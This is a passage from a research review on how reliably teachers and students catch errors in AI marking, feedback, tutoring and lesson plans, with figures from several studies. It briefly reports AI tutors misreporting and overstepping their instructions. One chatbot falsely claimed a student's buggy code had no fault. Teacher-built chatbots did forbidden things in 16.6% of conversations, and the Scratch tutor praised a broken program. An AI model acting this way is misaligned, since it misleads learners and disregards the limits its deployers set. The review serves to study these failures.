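Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors rely too little on AI and novices too much. The tutors were more willing than the lay people to reject GPT-4's verdicts, but no better at choosing which ones to reject. At these rates, the tutors would be more accurate than the lay people only if GPT-4 were right less than about 57% of the time.

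The study provides little evidence about the effect of real expertise, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, were no more accurate than the lay people. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the system was wrong. A teacher with twenty years' practice might have a similar advantage.

Showing GPT-4's reasoning made both groups trust it more. Tutors followed 75% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 66% when they saw only the verdict, and rejected fewer of its right ones. Their accuracy didn't change significantly, but the typical judgement took 10.3 seconds instead of 5.9. Reading explanations at that pace would add about an hour and a half for the science teacher with 1,200 marks.

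Neither group matched the 80% that GPT-4 scored alone, whatever form of help they received. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether people need to be involved in such decisions at all. A school might reasonably let the model's marks stand for a practice quiz. If the marks affect a pupil's future, the school would also need to know whether the model makes most of its errors on certain pupils' work, which average accuracy doesn't show.

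### Errors in written feedback

Teachers of large classes often can't write individual feedback, so without a model's comments students may get none. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback on a mock statistics exam held at the University of Munich in January 2024. Seventy students answered up to 38 questions, and GPT-4 commented on each answer using the lecturers' solutions. One researcher, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and marked some as wrong or misleading, and a colleague checked those.

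They found errors in 167 comments (6.99%), an average of more than two per student, even though GPT-4 had the correct answers. Comments on wrong answers, where students most needed an explanation, contained errors 11.1% of the time, about four times the 2.6% rate for comments on right answers.

Two questions accounted for 64 of the 167 errors, and thirteen questions had none. In one of those two, GPT-4 kept using an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had children as the number of children.

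Some errors came from the lecturers' own material. Ten students correctly wrote that holiday spending rose by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income. GPT-4 marked them wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, probably because the model solution said "30 cents". *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) similarly reports that the clearest failure it tested in AI markers was anchoring to the supplied reference material. A teacher could prevent this error on many papers by listing other acceptable answers in the mark scheme.

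GPT-4 is now well out of date, and a newer model would probably make fewer errors. Herklotz and colleagues' 7% also includes comments that might only confuse a first-year student. They had no human feedback for comparison.

### Tutors who approved every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a 2025 trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a prewritten hint or an online chat. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and one of 17 experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it.

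The tutors approved 74.4% of 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered only a character or two in another 2%, often to remove an emoji. Of the edits, 44.3% changed the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, and 19.5% changed the tone. So the tutors were mostly fixing sound mathematics that didn't suit the pupil at that moment.

The trial reports only five factual errors, or 0.14% of the drafts. But the tutors looked for errors only in drafts that someone had edited or replaced, so the count leaves out any wrong message that a tutor approved. The trial included no planted errors, so nobody knows what share of errors the tutors caught. Even if they caught only 30%, the total would be about 17, or 0.5% of the drafts.

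That is still far below the rate in the Munich exam. LearnLM was a newer model, and the platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. Essays and open questions rarely come with such precise information.

After help from the supervised model, 93.0% of pupils answered the same question correctly, compared with 91.2% after a human tutor's help and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2%, respectively. The model's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on that question could be due to chance, since the interval (−1.4 to 12.4) includes zero. A tutor read every message, so these results don't show how well pupils would learn from the model alone.

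Low error rates add up over a school year. No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* calculates that, at the trial's error rate, a pupil who received 50 messages in each of five lessons a week would meet about 12 errors in 35 weeks. A tutor who caught half of them would miss about six and would have to read 8,750 messages for that one pupil.

### Factual errors and weak lessons

A lesson plan can be factually correct and still be ineffective. A teacher can look up a date, but has to judge whether an activity will make pupils think.

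Factual errors are hard to spot outside a teacher's own subject. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated videos in four subjects. One biology video said that DNA is copied in the first stage of meiosis, a type of cell division, when it is copied before division begins. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they didn't know enough to judge. An AI system found the error. A supply teacher covering biology with an AI-written plan would be in much the same position as the raters and should check the main claims against a textbook.

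The largest analysis of lesson plans looked at teaching quality. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for plans on 53 topics in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for 13- and 14-year-olds. They classified the 2,230 activities in the 310 plans by the kind of thinking each required. In 45% of activities, pupils only had to remember something or listen to a presentation. In about 10%, they had to analyse, evaluate or create. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference.

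The researchers also found that 94% of activities included nothing on the history or views of marginalised groups. ChatGPT's plan on political courage covered the positions of Presidents Lincoln and Kennedy on civil rights but named no Black civil rights leader. A teacher could check every name and date in that plan without noticing this omission.

Trust and colleagues didn't count factual errors or compare the plans with teachers' own, so the study can't show that AI plans are worse. Pupils also have to learn some facts before they can analyse anything. The researchers used one-sentence prompts because most of the ten local teachers they consulted said they would write something similarly broad. The plans date from August 2024, and newer models with fuller instructions may do better.

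In *When the Prompting Stops* (2025), Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson interviewed 57 teachers in Sweden and Australia, who described reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely redoing what AI tools had produced. Much of this work depended on judging what would suit their own pupils, as the Eedi tutors did when they slowed down or ended a conversation. The interviews could not show which errors the teachers missed.

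In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured how giving teachers an AI assistant affected their pupils. They randomly chose some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools to receive the assistant, while the others taught as usual. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the experiment covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks in spring 2025. Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

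Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable and less interesting. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in the subject for its own sake) was 0.11 standard deviations lower, which is a small effect. If motivation follows a bell curve, a random pupil from the comparison group would be more motivated than a random pupil from the AI group about 53% of the time.

Average exam results didn't change, but among teachers whose pupils already had lower marks, the pupils of AI-assisted teachers did worse on external exams and became less confident. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. That would fit the findings on polished text, but the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the material. The assistant might have introduced errors or made lessons duller, or teachers might have prepared less.

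The comparison teachers could also use other AI tools, so the experiment tested access to one assistant rather than the use of AI in general. FutureEd quotes Sungu on using AI to prepare his university classes. He says the output "just looks great" at first, but on closer reading the examples and numbers don't make sense, and fixing them takes as much time as the tool saves.

### Checks that fit a teacher's day

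No teacher can closely examine 1,200 marks a week, so useful checks must find the most harmful errors in a few minutes. Few of these checks are supported by evidence from trials.

| Check | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a sample before seeing the AI's marks | Consistent harshness or leniency | Partly tested by Dong and colleagues, without a comparison group |
| Recheck answers on which several models disagree | Large errors in individual marks | Tested on physics answers, but not in a teacher's routine |
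| Recheck borderline and unexpectedly harsh marks | Errors that change a grade or discourage a pupil | No known trial |
| Read a few comments on each question | Feedback errors that recur across a class | No known trial |
| Let pupils appeal | Harsh marks and confusing feedback | No known trial |

In the study by Dong and colleagues, 12 raters scored every video on ten qualities before seeing the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered 26 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

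Raters who missed an error rarely adopted it. They revised their own score in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score, which is about 11 of 312 ratings. Scoring before they saw the AI's scores may have protected them, but confirming this would require a comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start. The raters also seldom changed their scores when the AI was right.

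Marking 20 of the 120 tests first would be a good way for the science teacher to detect a consistent error. If the teacher's total for a test typically differs from the model's by about one mark either way, the teacher can estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 marks from 20 tests. The sample is much less useful for finding rare errors. If the model has badly mismarked 3% of the tests, there is a 54% chance that the sample includes none of them.

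Disagreement between models can help find marking errors. In the physics study, several models marked the same answers, and the fifth of answers on which they disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total marking error. Sending that fifth to a person left the remaining answers with about half the average error of the full set. The teacher would still have 240 answers to mark, and errors that all the models shared would stay hidden.

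Checking only borderline marks takes less time. Suppose the pass mark is 25 out of 50 and the model's totals are never more than two marks out. Only pupils to whom the model gave 23 to 26 marks could have the wrong result. If there are 15 of them, rechecking their tests at two minutes each takes half an hour. This corrects any wrong pass-or-fail results, but not the feedback on the other 105 tests.

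The results from Greece are a reason to recheck harsh AI marks too, for example when a pupil scores far below their usual level. But a teacher who rechecks only low marks will correct only the errors that hurt pupils, which will raise the class average. Rechecking a few surprisingly high marks would help show whether the model is also too generous.

For feedback, the Munich results suggest sampling by question instead of by pupil. A teacher who read five comments on each of the 38 questions would read 190 comments instead of 2,389. A sample of five would include at least one error about 97% of the time if half the comments on a question were wrong, but only about 15% of the time if two of about 63 were wrong. After finding an error, the teacher could correct the mark scheme and run the feedback again.

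Appeals involve the pupil, who is the only reader with time to study each piece of work. No More Marking points out that when a teacher makes a mistake in class, two or three puzzled pupils usually raise their hands, but a pupil alone with a chatbot has no established way to object. Telling pupils that a model marked their work and giving them a simple form for querying the mark would give them a way to object.

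Pupils will rarely report a mark that is too high, and those who are confident or have insistent parents will probably appeal more often. Pupils also can't challenge feedback if they don't know enough to see that it is wrong. A teacher could make appeals fairer by giving the whole class the mark scheme for one question and asking everyone to check their mark against it.

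## Students relying on answers they cannot yet judge

A student revising statistics asks a chatbot what a p-value of 0.03 means in a problem about a new sleeping pill. The chatbot replies that there is a 3% chance that the pill doesn't work. The reply is clear but wrong. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the pill had no effect, results at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time, which is not the same as the chance that the pill doesn't work.

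The student's lecturer would recognise the mistake immediately but will probably never see it. Columbia University's *Categorizing student-AI interactions with custom chatbots in material and energy balances* notes that most commercial tools don't give instructors the chat logs. The student is therefore the only person reviewing the answer, and she needs the knowledge she was asking for to judge it.

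### Why novices struggle to check

Novices can check some parts of a chatbot's answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) points out that students can easily look up whether a cited reference exists, but need knowledge of the subject to detect flawed reasoning. Some answers are also easier to check than to produce. A student who can't solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can put the chatbot's answer, x = 2, back into the equation and see that it works, although this won't reveal that x = 3 works too. The student can't test an explanation of a p-value in a similar way.

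In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), students compared ChatGPT's answers with sample solutions. They judged the science well within the limits of their prior knowledge. Students with little prior knowledge found it much harder to tell a complete answer from one that contained nothing false but missed the key point of the problem.

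Even when something seems wrong, a novice may not know what to blame. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a chatbot that repeatedly failed to fix the faulty code in one student's exercise. It eventually claimed that the code had no fault, so the exercise had no solution. Anyone who could see the bug would have dismissed this claim, but the student was using the chatbot to find it. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) observes that a human teaching assistant who has doubts can recheck an answer or ask the course instructor.

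### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how often learners catch a chatbot's errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes the set-up. The team built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and were free to use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

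Participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Some may have noticed an error without pressing the report button, but their work suggests that most noticed nothing. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors.

The study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers didn't assign people to groups entirely at random, and the groups may have differed in other ways. However, only a very large difference in ability would explain a gap of at least 30 points. How much of the gap would last is less clear. Someone who copies a wrong answer gets that problem wrong, whether or not they still believe the mistake a week later. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and self-efficacy (people's belief in their ability to succeed).

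Why did people with a textbook beside them miss so much? Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. For someone who works this way:

Hit rate = share of errors that conflict with the student's knowledge × share of those conflicts the student acts on

Suppose a student knows enough to notice a conflict in 20% of the errors and acts on three quarters of those. The student then catches 15% of the errors, however good the textbook is. The share of errors where a student notices a conflict will usually be low, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. Some participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on new topics. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more errors.

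Participants who had used chatbots less or weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When participants encountered errors, accuracy fell most among women and among those who knew least about statistics. A chatbot tutor's errors may therefore do the most harm to students who most need help.

Prior knowledge also matters when the errors are the model's own. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 158 university students access to GPT-4o during a game theory assignment. They classified 47 students as mostly copying from the model, 24 as mainly correcting its errors and seven as mainly checking its answers. Most of the others tried the problems first or didn't use the model. With each step from low to medium to high prior knowledge, students were about 16 percentage points more likely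 to try the problems first, check the model's answers or correct its errors. Students who did so also scored higher on a later exam without AI, but this may be because stronger students had both better habits and better scores.

### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, then tested two changes to how a chatbot writes. Shorter replies helped people detect errors of logic, perhaps because a missing step is easier to see in a short reply. But people didn't consult other resources any more often. Shorter replies may therefore do little to help novices catch a false definition, such as the earlier one of the p-value, which they can detect only by checking another source.

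The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A student can't tell from constant doubt, or from a general warning, which replies to distrust. If nine in ten replies are right, a student who ignores the chatbot misses nine right replies for each wrong one she avoids. She then has to learn the material some other way, and Li and colleagues suggest that students need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

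A warning may not send students to another source either. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes a test of one with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave them error-free algebra hints that the researchers had written in advance. Pupils who read that the fox could make mistakes asked it for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups had similar error rates and took about the same time. The researchers think the warned pupils may have become more reflective, which is possible, but those pupils still sought the extra help from the fox.

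### When wrong feedback seemed to help

A randomised trial appears to contradict the first experiment by Li and colleagues. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth received none.

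Learners with accurate feedback and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly from a test before the problems to one afterwards, and both groups gained significantly more than learners without feedback. Learners whose feedback was half wrong did not improve significantly. Both tests used the same questions, so familiarity could account for some of the improvement, but the learners without feedback had also seen the questions before.

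Steinbach and colleagues think learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Those learners did spend longer on the problems and report more confusion than learners without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate as the errors increased, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. The usefulness ratings are harder to interpret because the published summary contradicts itself. It reports that the always-wrong group found the feedback more useful than the other groups did, and later that perceived usefulness declined with more errors.

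Li and colleagues compared misled learners with people who had an accurate chatbot, and scored problems that people solved with the chatbot's help, whereas Steinbach and colleagues compared misled learners with people who had no feedback, and scored a later test. Wrong feedback could harm a student's work on the current problem and still be better than no feedback if it makes her reconsider the problem.

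The errors in the mathematics trial were probably also easier to notice. Feedback that is wrong every time soon looks suspicious, and a learner who has just attempted a problem can compare the feedback with her own working. A mixture of right and wrong feedback is harder to sort out, which may be why the half-wrong group gained less, though with only about 63 people per group, the difference could also be due to chance. Students have even less reason to suspect a chatbot that is usually right, so the always-wrong condition is a poor guide to ordinary use.

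### Chatbots that teachers set up

Many teachers now write instructions for a chatbot and share the chatbot with their students. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 217 such chatbots from 85 college educators on a training course. The researchers analysed 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 of the chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. They used a language model to compare each conversation with the teacher's instructions, after its verdicts had agreed closely with their own on a sample of 45.

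| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Gave too much information or asked too many questions at once | 37.1% |
| Did something that the teacher had forbidden | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave away the full answer too early | 8.6% |

Errors can be harder to catch when a chatbot skips a step it was told to follow. Suppose the statistics lecturer tells the chatbot to have students explain a p-value in their own words before it helps them. If the chatbot skips this step, the student has no explanation of her own to compare with the chatbot's. The five busiest chatbots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations, so the rates depend heavily on those five. The language model that judged the conversations may also have missed some of the errors that the chatbots missed.

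The team then added instructions to ten of the chatbots, including to base claims on evidence and check their reasoning. They randomly assigned 200 college students to the original or modified versions. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1% (the interval for the reduction was 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points). But the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave the full answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. The participants were playing the part of a student for a few minutes, and the researchers didn't measure what they learned.

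### What teachers can do

A teacher can test a chatbot on the course's own questions before students use it. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) reports that a small model trained for a calculus course was 75.3% accurate on 150 representative questions. With that many questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 82%. Even after a perfect score, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

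A test run by an adult can also be too easy. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) reports on tests of a talking tutor for Scratch, a programming language for children. An adult tested it on 24 typical mistakes, describing the mistake at the start of each conversation. When an error was under discussion, the tutor failed to recognise it in 15.7% of its replies, compared with 61.5% when 23 children aged 9 to 13 used it on the same worksheet. Google had updated the model between the two tests, and the classroom was noisier, but the children also couldn't describe mistakes they hadn't recognised. One child complained to someone else that the tutor had responded with praise when told that the program didn't work.

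Models can look even better in tests on saved conversations. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic scorer to judge four commercial models' replies to students' mistakes. The models identified the mistake 91.5% to 100% of the time and located it 72.5% to 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a close relative of the model that missed most of the errors in the Scratch lessons, scored highest.

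Teachers should therefore test a chatbot with questions students have asked, including vague ones and ones that contain a mistake. The educators in *EduWild* typically spent 1.3 minutes on a conversation with their own chatbot, while their users spent 3.2. Some evidence supports testing as a way to measure errors. Testing also influenced Jacobs and colleagues, who limited the children to about 45 minutes with the tutor under a teacher's supervision. No trial appears to have examined whether testing first improves what students learn.

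Teachers can find failures that a test misses by reading a sample of real conversations, provided that the tool saves them and students know their teacher may read them. If 10.1% of conversations contain incorrect content, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If 2.1% do, the chance is only 35%. *EduWild* shows that this kind of review finds problems, and its trial suggests that fixing them makes a chatbot more accurate.

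A worked answer from the teacher gives students something reliable to compare with the chatbot's. The evidence that this helps them catch errors is indirect. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that personalised explanations from a language model did not improve on generic ones, and it suggests that novices may gain as much from comparing their own answer with the correct one, but its participants were not trying to catch a chatbot's errors. Participants in the statistics experiment also had a textbook and mostly failed to use it to catch errors, so a worked answer will probably help more if students have to look at it before moving on.

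Teaching students to check answers with methods from the subject itself has the best support from theory, but little from trials. For example, a statistics lecturer could show students how to test a definition on an extreme case. If a p-value were the chance that a pill doesn't work, a p-value of 0.9 from a trial with four patients would mean a 90% chance that the pill doesn't work, but four patients are too few to show that. Students can also practise on known errors. Nagashima and colleagues cite research by Booth and colleagues in which correcting wrong solutions led to deeper understanding than studying only right ones. At Columbia, chemical engineering students have used a chatbot that deliberately makes student-like errors, and a project there will examine which ways of using it are associated with evaluating AI errors better.

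Li suggests that students avoid chatbots when first learning a concept and use them for revision once they know the basics. This fits the finding that people who knew less lost more, although the experiment didn't compare early use with late use.

### Falling error rates

The Hechinger Report describes a study, published in May 2024, in which ChatGPT got about a third of algebra and statistics problems wrong. Later error rates are mostly lower, but they vary widely with the setting and with what researchers count:

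| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the Munich mock exam, 2024 | Comments with an error | 7.0% |
| LearnLM in supervised mathematics chats, 2025 | Drafts with a known factual error | 0.14% |
| Gemini in Scratch lessons, December 2025 | Replies with a central factual error | 17.0% |
| Teachers' own chatbots, 2025 to 2026 | Conversations with incorrect content | 10.1% |
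| Ten of those chatbots with extra instructions, 2026 | Conversations with incorrect content | 2.1% |

LearnLM was given detailed notes on each question, while the Scratch tutor had only a shared screen and a few spoken words to identify the problem from. A low error rate in one setting therefore doesn't mean the rate will be low in another.

Reviewers usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but this matters little for novices, who catch few errors anyway. Suppose a student has 30 conversations in a term, with at most one error in each. If 10.1% of conversations contain an error, she meets about three errors and, if she catches 15% of them, misses about 2.6. If only 2.1% do, she meets about 0.6, so she misses fewer even if she catches none. At that lower rate, she still has a 47% chance of meeting at least one error during the term.

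A chatbot that sometimes errs can also be worth having. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The learning gains from AI and expert human tutors were statistically equivalent. A rough way to weigh the benefit against the errors is:

Average gain = gain from an accurate chatbot − share of topics with an error × points lost on those topics

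Suppose an accurate chatbot raises scores by 10 points and an error lowers them by 35 points on the topic it affects, about the gap that Li and colleagues found. The average gain is 6.5 points if 10% of topics contain an error, 9.3 points if 2% do, and zero if about 29% do. For students who know little and lose more from each error, the gain would reach zero at a lower error rate, so a course's average could rise while its weakest students fall behind.

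A shared chatbot may also give the same wrong explanation to everyone who asks. If it explains p-values wrongly, dozens of students could repeat the mistake in the exam. The lecturer would then have a good chance of noticing the pattern and could correct the mistake for the whole class in one lecture.
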